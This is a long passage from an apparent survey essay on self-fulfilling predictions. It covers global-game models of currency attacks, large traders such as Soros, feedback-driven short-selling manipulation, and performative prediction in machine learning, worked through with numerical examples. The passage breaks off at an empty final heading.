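By the time Krugman conceded, Morris and Shin (1998) had found a different argument for a single outcome, which works even if the fundamentals aren't getting worse. In *Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks*, they objected that the three zones don't explain why an attack comes when it does. They noted that, by most accounts, the ERM had been ripe for attack for at least two years before its crisis. They changed one assumption, so that each trader sees θ with a slight private error rather than exactly. Economists call this kind of model a global game.

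*Does One Soros Make a Difference?* (Corsetti, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2004) starts with a simple version in which all traders are small, and later adds a large one. Attacking costs t and brings in 1 if the peg falls, so an attacker gains 1 − t if it falls and loses t if it holds. Staying out pays nothing. Each trader attacks if her signal, which is θ plus her error, is below some cutoff x*. The peg falls whenever θ is at or below some threshold θ*. Two conditions determine x* and θ*.

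The first is the critical-mass condition. At the threshold, just enough traders attack to break the peg:

share of signals below x* when strength is θ* = θ*

The second is the cutoff condition. A trader whose signal is exactly x* expects to break even, so her probability of success equals the cost:

probability that strength is below θ*, given signal x* = t

A trader at the threshold strength θ* gets a signal below x* if her error is less than x* − θ*. The left side of the first condition is the probability of this. Now take a trader whose signal is x*, and who knows nothing else about the peg. The true strength is below θ* only if her error is more than x* − θ*. The left side of the second condition is the probability of that. An error must be either less or more than x* − θ*, so the two probabilities add up to 1:

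θ* + t = 1, and therefore θ* = 1 − t

The threshold does not depend on the size of the errors. Suppose that t is 0.3 and that errors are spread evenly between −0.01 and 0.01. The threshold θ* is then 0.7 and the cutoff x* is 0.704. If the strength of fundamentals is 0.69, every trader's signal is below the cutoff, so they all attack and the peg falls. A small rise in strength to 0.71 is enough to save the peg, because only 20% of traders then attack and 71% are needed to break it.

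The trader at the cutoff doesn't know whether most other traders' signals are higher or lower than hers, so she regards every possible turnout, from nobody to everybody, as equally likely. Breaking a peg of strength 0.7 takes a turnout of at least 70%. She gives that a probability of 30%, so her expected gain from attacking just covers a cost of 0.3.

Traders can't simply agree to leave a peg of strength 0.5 alone, because its viability is never common knowledge. A trader whose signal is 0.50 knows that the peg isn't hopeless. But another trader's signal may be up to 0.02 lower, and that trader has to allow for a third whose signal is lower still. Each "everyone knows" added to the statement "everyone knows that everyone knows the peg isn't hopeless" makes it harder to support, and in this example the chain fails at the 26th step. Common knowledge would require the chain to go on for ever.

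This matters because a trader whose signal is below −0.01 is certain that the peg will fall, and attacks whatever others do. Traders with slightly higher signals expect enough of those attackers to make joining worthwhile, so they attack too, and the same reasoning then applies to traders with higher signals still. Similar reasoning works downwards from traders whose signals are so high that they are sure an attack would fail, and who therefore hold back. The two lines of reasoning meet at 0.704, so each signal leaves a trader only one reasonable choice.

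In this model, a trader who knew θ and t could foresee the outcome, but she could not choose it by making a prediction. She also could not choose it by pointing to public events unrelated to the fundamentals, which economists call sunspots. Heinemann and Illing (2000), in *Speculative Attacks*, showed that the outcome stays unique even if traders are free to react to sunspots.

But fundamentals determine the outcome in a weaker sense here than in Krugman's first model. A peg of strength 0.65 would survive if everyone left it alone. It falls because all the traders expect one another to attack. Their shared belief is still self-fulfilling, although none of them can choose a different one. The threshold also depends on the cost of attacking. Raising t from 0.3 to 0.5 would save every peg with strength between 0.5 and 0.7, even if the government's finances and resolve stayed the same.

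### How public information brings the choice back

Morris and Shin's argument works only if traders rely mainly on private information. If everyone also sees the same public figure, each trader knows something about what the others are thinking, and it becomes easier to act together. Angeletos and Werning, in *Crises and Prices* (2006), give the exact limit. With normally distributed errors, the outcome is always unique only if

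typical private error ≤ 2.5 × (typical public error)²

where 2.5 is a rounded value of √(2π). If a published estimate of θ has a typical error of 0.1, private errors must be no larger than about 0.025. If the public error falls to 0.05, the limit for private errors falls to about 0.006. So an accurate public source can restore multiple equilibria even among traders who are much better informed than the source itself.

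Market prices can bring back multiple equilibria without anyone making an announcement. When traders have better private information, they bet more heavily on it, and the price they all watch becomes more accurate. In Angeletos and Werning's basic model, the price's error is proportional to the square of the private error. Suppose a private error of 0.2 gives a price error of 0.4. The limit on private error for a unique outcome is then 0.4, so there is only one outcome. If the private error halves to 0.1, the price error falls to 0.1 and the limit to 0.025, so multiple equilibria return. Morris and Shin found that very accurate private information leaves only one outcome, but here it allows more than one.

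Much the same happens if traders watch one another's actions instead of a price. Angeletos and Werning mention bank runs, where news coverage of a panic may lead other depositors to withdraw their money, and Argentina in 2001, where the press widely reported falling bank deposits before the crisis. They acknowledge that the result depends on how prices reflect traders' information. If some unrelated disturbance always keeps the price from being very accurate, the outcome becomes unique again once the errors in traders' private information are small enough.

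A central bank's defence of its peg is also public information. The bank might try to save the peg by raising interest rates, which increases t and so lowers the threshold, 1 − t. *Signaling in a Global Game* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2006) shows why this may not work. A very weak bank gains too little from keeping its peg to justify raising rates, and a very strong one faces too small an attack to need to. Traders who see the bank raise rates can therefore infer that it is somewhere in between, where their own expectations matter most.

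There are then several equilibria. In one, traders ignore interest rates, so the bank has no reason to raise them. In others, traders back off once the rate reaches a particular level, and a bank of middling strength raises it to exactly that level. The traders' expectations determine which level works, or whether any does. The three economists call this a policy trap. Even a central bank, which is about as powerful as an actor in a currency market can be, can't decide by itself how traders will interpret its actions.

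Morris and Shin were more hopeful about announcements. They argued that a prominent public statement could calm a market by restoring common knowledge that a peg was viable. They thought the Clinton administration's $40 billion rescue package for the Mexican peso worked more because it was so public than because of its size. But in their model, common knowledge makes calm possible without guaranteeing it. In the earlier example with a t of 0.3, if traders have only private information, a peg of strength 0.65 falls and one of strength 0.75 stands. If a trusted speaker tells everyone the exact strength, the weaker peg may survive, but the stronger one may fall.

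An actor who wants a particular outcome therefore has to do more than inform people. Once several outcomes are possible, traders may settle on one because of a cue that would have had no effect before, such as a speaker's remark that the peg is finished. Someone with the whole market's attention might supply both the information that makes several outcomes possible again and the cue that leads traders to one of them, though she can't learn from these models which cue they will follow. She also has to pick a peg in the middle zone, because traders won't be able to break a stronger one even if they all believe her. In *Coordination and Policy Traps*, an earlier version of their paper, Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan found that even with multiple equilibria, a devaluation becomes less likely as the fundamentals get stronger, whatever traders expect.

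## The view that size and visibility give an actor a lever

At the height of the Asian crisis, Soros and Mahathir Mohamad, then prime minister of Malaysia, argued bitterly in public over whether large speculators were bringing down currencies. The models described so far can't settle that argument, because every trader in them is too small to matter. Corsetti and colleagues therefore added one large trader to the global game to study how much his influence depends on how much currency he can sell, how much he knows, and whether other traders can see what he does.

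The large trader can sell a share λ of all the money that traders could use against the peg, and the small traders together can sell the remaining 1 − λ. The other rules are the same as before, so θ is still the share of the money needed to break the peg, and an attack still costs t and brings in 1 if it succeeds. Everyone also knows whether the large trader's errors about θ are typically smaller or larger than the small traders'.

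In the examples here, t is 0.4 and λ, the large trader's share of the market's selling power, is 0.2. Without him, the peg falls if θ is below 1 − t, or 0.60. If one trader had all the money, he alone could break any peg with a θ up to 1.

Size alone has little effect. In *The Role of Large Players in Currency Crises*, Corsetti, Pesenti and Roubini (2002) consider a market where everyone has the same accurate information about the peg's strength, θ. If all the traders were small, a peg of strength 0.15 could survive as long as each expected the others to stay out. A trader of size 0.2 can break that peg alone, so it is certain to fall. He can't break a peg of strength 0.5 alone, and the others can't infer from his presence which outcome to expect, so it may stand or fall, as it could without him.

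### A large trader whom nobody can see

With private information, his influence extends to stronger pegs. Suppose that all the traders know θ quite accurately, that he knows it far more accurately than the rest, and that they all act at once without seeing one another's trades. He attacks whenever the peg is weak enough to fall with his help. A small trader therefore doesn't need to worry about his mistakes, only about whether θ is below the threshold. By the same reasoning that gave 1 − t earlier, 60% of the small traders attack a peg that is exactly at the threshold. Adding his money to theirs gives

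threshold = λ + (1 − λ)(1 − t) = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68

The threshold rises by 0.08, which is less than his 0.2 share of the money. If small traders held that share, they would still attack with 60% of it, or 0.12, at the threshold, whereas he attacks with all of it.

A peg of strength 0.65 now falls, although the large trader supplies less than a third of the selling needed to break it. The small traders supply the rest because they expect him to attack and think other small traders expect it too. Corsetti and his co-authors conclude that a large trader makes crises more common mainly by making other traders more aggressive, and less through his own selling.

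A large trader who knows much less than the others has no such effect. If his share λ is no greater than t, the threshold stays at 0.60, because the small traders' positions offset his erratic ones. With half the money, he would raise it only to 0.67, compared with 0.80 if he were well informed.

These figures apply to limiting cases, in which everyone's errors are tiny but one side's are far smaller than the other's. When the errors are larger, the effect is less certain, and a large trader might even make a collapse less likely for pegs of certain strengths. A referee suggested to the four economists that a badly informed large trader might make the others more cautious, since they could not rely on him. The economists found no such case in their simulations, but they left the question open.

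### Being seen to attack first

The model then lets the traders watch one another over two rounds. Anyone may attack in either round, but a trader who has attacked can't back out. Small traders wait for the second round because nobody would notice if one of them attacked early, and by waiting she can see what the large trader does. The large trader has no reason to wait, because he won't learn anything from the small traders in the first round, and they may follow if he attacks then.

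Suppose the large trader is much better informed than the small traders, and they see him attack. He would do this only if he expected the peg to fall once they had reacted, and he is so rarely wrong that they can treat its fall as almost certain. Paying 0.4 for an almost certain 1 is a good trade whatever a small trader's own signal is, so they all attack too. Total selling is then 0.2 + 0.8 = 1, enough to break any peg with a θ up to 1. He foresees this, so he attacks every peg that weak. If he doesn't attack, the small traders infer that even the whole market couldn't break the peg, and none of them attacks.

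The result does not depend on his size, as long as he is large enough for the small traders to notice him. They follow him because of what they learn about θ from his trade, and they would do the same if he had 1% of the money.

If the large trader is poorly informed, the other traders learn nothing about θ from seeing him attack, but they know that 0.2 is already committed. As before, 60% of them attack at the threshold, which is therefore 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68. If they see him stay out, they have to break the peg without his money, and the threshold is only 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. The two thresholds differ by his share, 0.20.

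The table gives the threshold below which a peg falls in each case, for large traders of three sizes, with t at 0.4.

| Large trader | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well informed, hidden | 0.604 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Poorly informed, hidden | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Well informed, seen to attack | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Well informed, seen to hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Poorly informed, seen to attack | 0.604 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
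| Poorly informed, seen to hold back | 0.594 | 0.48 | 0.30 |

In these models, a well-informed trader whom everyone watches comes closest to making his own prediction come true. A peg of strength 0.50 would have fallen without him, so his bet only predicts the outcome. A peg of strength 0.90 would have survived in a market of small traders, but it falls because they see him bet against it, so his bet is both a correct forecast and a cause of the fall. Soros's 1992 bet against the pound could fit either case, depending on how weak the peg already was.

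No signal, however, can break a peg whose strength, θ, is above 1. If the large trader attacked a peg of strength 1.05 and every small trader followed him, the attack would still fail and they would all lose what it cost them. The small traders can trust his signal because he is betting his own money, which someone who only announces that a currency will fall doesn't have to do.

The zeros in the table overstate his power to save a peg. A peg of strength 0.30 would survive if he held back, but he never holds back from a peg that weak, because that would mean giving up an easy profit. The small traders stay out only because they take his absence as a sign that the peg is strong. If they suspected that the government had paid him to stay away, they could learn nothing about θ from his absence. They would presumably return to their own signals, as they do when he is poorly informed, and the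 peg would fall.

In the model, everyone knows how good the large trader's information is, but traders in real markets have to judge this from his reputation. Corsetti, Pesenti and Roubini report anecdotal evidence that banks in the 1990s lent to hedge funds and handled their trades partly to find out what the funds were doing. They argue that even a modest bet by such a fund can lead many other investors to make the same bet, so that total selling is several times the fund's own position. A fund with a better reputation than it deserved could presumably have the same effect until losses led its followers to stop copying it.

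In *Big elephants in small ponds*, Bannier found that a large trader's effect also depends on market sentiment, and that a bigger trader makes a crisis more likely if the market believes the fundamentals are weak.

### Reasons to wait, hide or defend the peg

The result for the visible trader assumes that he gains if the currency falls, that nobody can reverse a position, and that waiting costs nothing. Changing any of these assumptions can weaken or reverse his influence.

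The second assumption makes his attack convincing. If he could quietly buy the currency back before the outcome was known, attacking would commit him to less, and the others would learn less from it.

The assumption that waiting is free is doubtful, because a trader who sells a weak currency early usually gives up a high interest rate. Bjønnes, Holden and colleagues (2014), in *‘Large’ versus ‘small’ players*, therefore let the large trader join at the last moment. He then gives up almost no interest, but he is too late to help the attack succeed and may miss the currency's fall. He attacks early only if the interest he gives up is small or the attack needs his help.

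The large trader is also harder to see in the model, since currency traders don't have to disclose their positions. Each small trader observes only θ, the strength of the peg, minus the large trader's early sales, with some error. A reading of 0.5 could mean a peg of strength 0.5 with no early sales, or a peg of strength 0.7 against which he has already sold 0.2. He can still encourage an attack by making the peg look weaker, but the small traders can't simply copy his trades.

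Bjønnes and his co-authors compared this model with weekly records of currency trading in Norway and Sweden. In three attacks on the Norwegian krone, in 1992, 1997 and 1998, foreign traders moved last. In the 1998 attack on the Swedish krona they moved early. Swedish interest rates had not risen, so they had little to gain by waiting. These results fit the model, but they cover only four attacks and use foreigners as a rough stand-in for large traders. As evidence that foreigners are large traders, the economists note that foreign customers of Swedish banks tend to trade in bigger amounts than local ones.

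Li and Milne (2014), in *The role of a large trader in a dynamic currency attack model*, likewise found that a large trader with precise information tends to join an attack late. In their model, a perfectly informed large trader still speeds up the collapse, because small traders attack sooner when he is in the market, but a large trader with noisy information may delay it.

Corsetti, Pesenti and Roubini point out that even a trader who wants followers prefers to trade in secret while he is building a position, because others who copied him would drive the price against him or raise the interest rate he has to pay. He gains from telling people what he has done, which traders call "talking one's book", only once the position is built. A currency peg makes it easier to build the position in secret, since the central bank has promised to sell him dollars at a fixed price. If the currency floated,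 he would have to find buyers for it.

Some large investors would rather the currency didn't fall. The 2004 paper gives the example of an American pension fund that owns shares in a country whose currency is under attack. The fund might join an attack it expected to succeed anyway, but it would prefer no attack, and its presence makes one less likely. Other large investors bet the opposite way. Some hedge funds reportedly bet on the Indonesian rupiah in the winter of 1997 and lost heavily when most of the market sold it.

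*Defense Feedback and Global-Game Selection* (Lukyanov and Yosifov, 2026) models a large investor who wants a currency peg to survive and can secretly pay to defend it. He does this only when his signal of the peg's strength is middling, because he can't save a very weak peg and a strong one doesn't need him. The more often small traders expect him to step in, the less willing they are to attack, and either a high or a low expectation can turn out to be correct. For one set of parameter values, Lukyanov and Yosifov proved that there are exactly three equilibria in which each small trader attacks when their signal is below some cutoff. Without the investor's help, the peg falls at strengths up to about 0.004 in the first, 0.044 in the second and 0.081 in the third.

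The two economists chose extreme numbers to prove that the effect can occur, and they don't claim that it is common. In their example, the defender has 80% as much money as all the attackers combined, and attacking costs 92% of what it can win. A large and secretive actor can therefore bring back the multiple equilibria that Morris and Shin had removed. His money then makes several outcomes possible but doesn't determine which one happens.

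### Selling a share until the firm cancels its plans

In all these currency models, the fundamentals (θ) stay the same whatever the traders do, so traders can exploit a weakness in the peg but can't create one. A large trader would have a different kind of power if his trades could damage the fundamentals.

It is hard to profit from moving a price by trading. Someone who sells a share short pushes the price down as he sells and up again as he buys back, so he tends to sell low and buy high. *Manipulation and the Allocational Role of Prices* (Goldstein and Guembel, 2008) describes an exception. Managers sometimes learn from their own share price, because investors may know things about competitors or future demand that the managers don't. If a manager takes a falling price as bad news and cancels a good project, the shares really are worth less, and the short seller can buy them back cheaply.

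Suppose a firm has a project that will add $30 to the value of each share if conditions are good and subtract $10 if they are bad, with equal odds of each. The project is worth $10 a share on average, so the firm will go ahead unless it learns something discouraging. (The prices below are only the part of the share price that comes from the project.) A speculator has an 80% chance of finding out whether conditions are good or bad. Otherwise, he knows no more than the firm.

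He can trade one share in each of two rounds before the firm decides. In each round, another trader is equally likely to buy a share, sell one or do nothing, for reasons unrelated to the project. The firm and the dealer who sets the price see only the total of the orders.

If the speculator learns that conditions are good, he buys, and if he learns that they are bad, he sells. Suppose he learns nothing and sells anyway. When the firm sees more selling than buying, it knows that he either has bad news or has no news. Bad news is twice as likely, with a probability of 40% against 20%. The project is then worth

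(0.4 × (−10) + 0.2 × 10) / 0.6 = −$3.33

per share on average, so the firm cancels it.

In two cases out of three, his first sale shows up in the total, so the price drops to zero before the sale goes through and he makes nothing. In the third case, the other trader buys, which hides his sale, and he gets $11.33 for his share. He then sells a second share. Two times out of three, this sale shows up, the firm cancels the project, and he keeps the whole $11.33. If another purchase hides the second sale, the firm goes ahead with the project, and he makes $1.33 on average. Overall, his average profit is $2.67.

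Of this profit, $0.44 comes from the first price being too high. Buyers pay $11.33 for a project worth $10 on average because they expect the speculator's trades to help the firm decide, but he knows that this time he has no information for the firm to learn from. The remaining $2.22 comes from the damage his trades do to the firm's decision. When he sells without information, the firm goes ahead only one time in nine with a project it should have accepted, compared with one time in three if he stays out of the first round.

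The firm can't solve the problem by ignoring its share price, because the speculator usually does have information. In this example, the project is worth $11.78 a share on average to a firm that watches the price and $10 to one that doesn't. The speculator's false signal works because most of his signals are true. Traders who never have private information can't copy him, since they would sometimes sell while he was buying on good news.

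This mechanism complicates the view that weak fundamentals determine the outcome and speculators only trigger it. Anyone who examined the firm after it cancelled the project would find that its prospects had worsened, and might conclude that the short seller had noticed the decline rather than caused it. Goldstein and Guembel suggest that currency attacks may work similarly, with a falling currency causing an economic collapse that pushes it down further, but they model only the case of a firm.

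### Why buyers can't do the same

A speculator without information might hope to do the opposite and buy shares to encourage a firm to invest. Suppose another project would add $10 a share in good conditions and lose $30 in bad ones, so the firm would normally reject it. If his buying persuades the firm to go ahead, he owns shares in a company whose new project loses an average of $10 a share. He has also overpaid for them, because the price included the value of information he didn't have. Misleading a firm lowers its value whether it wrongly invests or wrongly decides not to, and only someone who has sold its shares short gains from that.

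This asymmetry depends on the firm using the price only as information. A high share price can also be directly useful, as it was for the conglomerates Soros described, which paid for other companies with their own expensive shares. Goldstein and Guembel mention a 2004 model by Khanna and Sonti in which buying can increase a firm's value. A trader who already owns shares may then buy more to protect his holding, even though his information about the firm is negative. So a buyer may also have some power when a firm can use its high share price.

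### What limits the short seller

The manipulator needs a project that is barely worth doing. If the first project would add $35 a share or lose $5, the firm would still value it at $1.67 after heavy selling, and would go ahead. Firms with clearly good projects are safe from him, much as pegs with a θ above 1 are safe from any attack. He also needs two rounds of trading, so that he can sell at a good price before the selling does damage. Manipulation is more likely when the project's outcome is very uncertain, and when the firm expects to learn a lot from the market.

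A fee on short selling can drive out the manipulator. In the example, a speculator who has bad news makes $7.11 on average from selling, while one who has none makes $2.67. If nothing else changed, a total cost of $4 would stop the second and still leave the first with a profit. Too high a fee would drive out honest sellers as well. *Price Informativeness and Corporate Investment*, a later model of the same problem, also finds that a moderate cost removes the incentive to manipulate, while a higher one makes prices less informative. Managers in that model can also counter manipulation by having the firm buy its own shares, which signals that they have good information.

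Goldstein and Guembel suggest that a firm might instead commit to investing unless selling is very heavy, for instance by rewarding its manager for going ahead. The firm would then sometimes carry out bad projects, but a speculator without information would risk holding a short position in a firm that invested after all.

There is less evidence that manipulation of this kind happens. Goldstein and Guembel cite a 2002 study by Desai and colleagues, who found that stock exchanges were more likely to delist heavily shorted shares. This could be because short selling harmed the firms or because short sellers were good at spotting firms already in trouble. To distinguish between these explanations, one would have to know whether the cancelled projects would have made money, which can't be observed.

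A firm's reaction can also reduce the profit of a short seller whose bad news is true. Edmans, Goldstein and Jiang (2015), in *Feedback Effects, Asymmetric Trading, and the Limits to Arbitrage*, studied a trader who knows that a firm is about to make a mistake. If he sells, the price falls, and the manager notices and may drop the plan. The firm is then worth more than the trader expected, so his sale acts as a self-defeating prediction and he makes less money. Knowing this, he may not trade, and then the manager never gets the warning.

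## The view that a forecast which comes true need not serve its maker

A short seller whose trades lead a firm to drop a good project profits when his prediction comes true, but a bank can lose money when its forecast does. Suppose a bank predicts that an applicant may well default and charges him a high interest rate to cover the risk. The larger payments make him more likely to default. If he does, the bank was right, but it has lost money partly because it acted on its own forecast.

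*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) uses a loan like this to introduce a theory of machine-learning models that change the data they predict. The theory distinguishes two senses in which such a model can be right, but a model that is right in either sense need not benefit its owner.

### Two ways to be right

A model has adjustable settings, or parameters, written θ (unrelated to the θ used for the strength of a currency peg). In a bank's model, θ might contain the weights given to an applicant's income and past debts. Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data come from the same source whatever θ is.

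Perdomo and colleagues dropped the assumption that data come from a fixed source. They used a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the distribution of the data once model θ is in use. D(θ) describes the response to a whole model, just as the response function R describes the response to a single published forecast. A model can change people's features as well as their outcomes. For example, loan applicants may change their payment habits to look safer.

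Let Risk(θ, D) be the average loss of model θ on data D, where the loss measures how far each prediction misses. The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data that its own use produces:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ))

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data it has produced. With "arg min" standing for the θ that makes an expression smallest, the two conditions are

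θ_PO = arg min over θ of Risk(θ, D(θ))

θ_PS = arg min over θ of Risk(θ, D(θ_PS))

The first line compares models on data that change with each model, while the second compares them all on the same data. An owner who collects fresh data and refits a stable model gets the same model back.

*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) compares optimal and stable models to positions in a game. The owner of an optimal model moves first and anticipates the response, much like a large trader who attacks early so that others will follow. The owner of a stable model only makes the best reply to the current data.

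### A coin that responds to its forecast

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. Each coin carries a mark x, either +1 or −1, and

chance of heads = 1/2 + μx + εθx

forecast of heads = 1/2 + θx

Here μ is the bias that comes with the mark, and ε is the strength of the forecast's effect. The loss is the squared gap between forecast and outcome, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0. This example uses μ = 0.1, ε = 0.25 and only coins marked +1, since the others are their mirror image. If the forecast is 50%, these coins land heads 60% of the time, and each extra percentage point in the forecast raises the chance of heads by a quarter of a point.

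A forecaster who first publishes a 50% chance of heads sees 60% heads, so she publishes 60% next. That forecast raises the share of heads to 62.5%, so she publishes 62.5%, then 63.1%, and eventually settles at 63.3%. This is the stable point, θ_PS = μ/(1 − ε) = 0.133 (measured from 50%), where the forecast exactly matches the share of heads.

It doesn't have the lowest loss, however. The performative risk works out as

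PR(θ) = 1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ²

which is lowest at θ_PO = μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.20. The forecaster then publishes 70% and gets 65% heads. Her average loss is 0.230, against 0.232 at the stable point.

A wrong forecast can beat a right one because squared loss has two parts:

(forecast − true chance)² + true chance × (1 − true chance)

The second part is the coin's unpredictability, which is 0.25 for a fair coin and zero for a coin that always lands the same way. The forecaster's exaggeration adds 0.0025 to the first part and subtracts 0.0047 from the second.

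Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables*, found that the more strongly forecasts pull outcomes toward themselves, the more extreme the best forecast becomes. In one case of their model, a coin would land heads 60% of the time without a forecast, and publishing one moves the chance of heads halfway from 60% to the forecast. A forecast of 60% is exactly right and has an expected squared error of 0.24. A forecast of 100% raises the chance of heads to only 80%, but its expected squared error is 0.20, the lowest possible. If forecasts instead push outcomes away from themselves, the best forecast in a single round is too close to 50%.

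A forecaster who updates faster than people react has no reason to exaggerate if she cares only about the current round, but she does if she also cares about the next one.

### When retraining settles down

The coin forecaster reached the stable point just by refitting her model to the latest data. Perdomo and colleagues proved that this works whenever ε < γ/β. The three symbols are:

- ε, the sensitivity: the furthest the data can move when θ changes by one unit. The distance between two sets of data is the least amount of shifting needed to turn one into the other.
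- β, the smoothness: the most that the slope of the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit.
- γ, the strong convexity: the least that the loss curves upwards as θ changes. A large γ means a steep-sided bowl with a clear lowest point.

When the model changes by one unit, the data move by at most ε, which changes the slope of the loss by at most βε. If the loss has curvature γ, its lowest point then moves by at most βε/γ. If that number is below 1, each round of retraining changes the model less than the round before, and the model converges to a single stable point. For the coin, β and γ are both 2, so each step is a quarter of the last, going from 10 percentage points to 2.5 and then 0.6.

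If the condition fails, retraining may never settle. In another of their examples, the outcome is 1 when the forecast is below 1/2 and 0 otherwise, so retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever. No forecast is stable, but the optimal one is 1/2, which is off by 1/2 every time.

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, call the assumption of weak, smooth effects "patently false in practice". Doctors often treat every patient above a cutoff for predicted risk, so a tiny change in the prediction can make the outcome jump. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that even without jumps, when effects are slightly stronger than the assumption allows, finding a stable point can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, which has no known fast method.

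*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) proves the more optimistic result that retraining, with suitable adjustments, can converge even when the model strongly affects the outcome, as long as part of the outcome doesn't depend on the model.

### Learning and steering

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner divide performative risk into two parts. Let φ be the model now in use and θ a possible replacement:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

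The first term is the new model's loss on current data. Lowering it is learning, which is all that ordinary machine learning does. The bracketed term is the change in loss from moving the data, and lowering it is steering. For example, a video platform can learn what its visitors like, or it can push them towards tastes that are easier to predict.

Suppose the coin forecaster moves her forecast from 63.3% to 70%. On the old flips, 70% is the worse forecast, with a loss of 0.2367 instead of 0.2322. But publishing it shifts the coin towards heads, and this steering lowers the loss by 0.0067 to 0.2300, which more than makes up for the worse learning.

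She couldn't have discovered this from her records. At the stable point, every other forecast looks worse on the flips she has seen, which is why Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers. After the switch, she would even seem to have made a mistake, because 65% of coins would land heads and a forecast of 65% would have had a loss of 0.2275 on the same flips. But if she then published 65%, the share of heads would drop to 63.75% and her loss would rise to 0.2313.

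### Retraining towards the worst forecast

Perdomo and colleagues also proved that stable and optimal models are never further apart than 2Lε/γ, where L is the most the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. Despite this bound, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) showed in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that retraining can still produce the worst possible model.

Their abstract example has the same arithmetic as a fair coin that responds strongly to the forecast, with μ = 0 and ε = 0.75. Suppose the forecaster starts by publishing 100%, which ties with 0% for the lowest possible loss. The coin lands heads 87.5% of the time, and her loss is 0.125. She retrains and publishes 87.5%, which would have done better on the flips she has just seen. But the share of heads falls to 78.1%, and her loss rises to 0.180. She then publishes 78.1%, and her loss rises to 0.210. As she keeps retraining,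 her forecast approaches 50%, where it is exactly right but her loss is 0.25, the highest that any forecast could give her.

This can happen when ε lies between γ/(2β) and γ/β, which for the coin is between 0.5 and 1. The response is then weak enough for retraining to converge but strong enough to reward steering heavily. The limit on the distance between the stable and optimal points rules out no forecast here, because it is 0.75 and every forecast is within 0.5 of the stable one.

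Miller and colleagues found that performative risk has a single valley below the lower threshold, provided the data also meet a further condition on how they respond. A forecaster can then find the optimum by small adjustments. In some cases this holds however strong the response is. One of their examples is an election forecast in which a large predicted margin keeps some voters at home.

The extreme forecasts for the fair coin are better if the goal is to make the coin easier to predict, but people whose fortunes depend on it might prefer it to stay fair.

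### Forecasts that pass every test

In 2025, Perdomo examined forecasts that look faultless. A forecaster is calibrated if events she gives a 30% chance happen 30% of the time. A stricter standard, multicalibration, requires this within every group an examiner chooses to check, such as smokers over 60. For events that either happen or don't, this means that none of the examiner's tests can distinguish the real outcomes from outcomes drawn at random using the forecast probabilities.

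Perdomo proved that a forecaster can come as close to this standard as she likes, even if outcomes jump in response to forecasts, provided that the forecasts don't change people's features. The 1954 theorem showed that a correct forecast exists when the response is continuous, but gave no general method for finding one. In one method that Perdomo uses, the forecaster keeps a record of her past errors. For each forecast she could give a new person, she adds up those errors, giving most weight to those for similar people who received similar forecasts. She picks the forecast for which the total is zero, so that her past errors give no reason to go higher or lower. If no forecast makes the total zero, she predicts 0 or 1. After many rounds she has a collection of forecasting rules, and she picks one at random for each new prediction. Quadrupling the data roughly halves the remaining error.

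Forecasts that come true can still be worthless. In Perdomo's example of an event whose probability is always one percentage point away from the forecast, random forecasts close to 50% can pass every continuous test almost perfectly. Yet their average squared loss is about 0.25, the worst available, compared with 0.01 for publishing 0% or 100%. Someone examining the record would find no sign that the forecasts influenced anything.

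Perdomo concludes that a good forecaster has to steer the outcome, but squared loss gives no basis for choosing the direction. Suppose an event almost never happens when the forecast is 0% and almost always happens when it is 100%, and both forecasts have a squared loss of 0.01. If the event is a bank failure, whether it happens matters far more than the forecaster's score.

### The forecaster's own goal

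The actor's own goal is therefore separate from both stability and optimality. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) observes that earlier research on performative prediction largely focused on stability and accuracy, and focuses instead on the welfare of the people who ask for the forecasts.

In the first coin example, with μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.25, the forecaster can publish any probability from 0% to 100% for coins marked +1.

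| What the forecaster wants | Forecast | Heads | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| To be exactly right (stable) | 63.3% | 63.3% | 0.232 |
| The lowest loss (optimal) | 70% | 65% | 0.230 |
| As many heads as possible | 100% | 72.5% | 0.275 |
| As few heads as possible | 0% | 47.5% | 0.475 |

A forecaster who earns a dollar for each head gains about nine cents per coin, on average, by publishing 100% instead of the correct 63.3%. One who loses a dollar for each head saves about sixteen cents per coin by publishing 0%. Neither forecast matches the resulting probability of heads, but both move that probability the way the forecaster wants. Her forecast can move it within a 25-point range, from 47.5% to 72.5%, and the width of that range depends on ε, not on her accuracy.

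One can fit such a goal into the theory by changing the loss. Perdomo mentions a loss of −y, which falls as the outcome y rises. The optimal model is then the one that best serves the goal. But because this loss depends only on the outcome, all models score the same on any given data, so every model is stable and retraining gives no guidance.

Switching from accuracy to steering outcomes may take little work. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) trains a model to estimate how each possible prediction would affect the outcome. The same model can then be used to aim for accuracy or for a chosen outcome, depending on the rule that selects the prediction, and the paper warns of the ethical problems this raises. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes that firms whose predictions have enough influence over people, known as performative power, can steer them towards whatever is most profitable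 for the firm.

The table probably overstates how well the dishonest forecaster does. In the basic theory, the same model always produces the same data, so she can publish 100%, miss by 27.5 points every time and keep all her influence. Rochberg expected a source that keeps getting things wrong to lose its audience, which would shrink ε. Farina and Perdomo describe later versions of the theory in which the data depend on the whole history of earlier models, and these seem better suited to an actor with a reputation to lose.

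### Accurate predictions that harm patients

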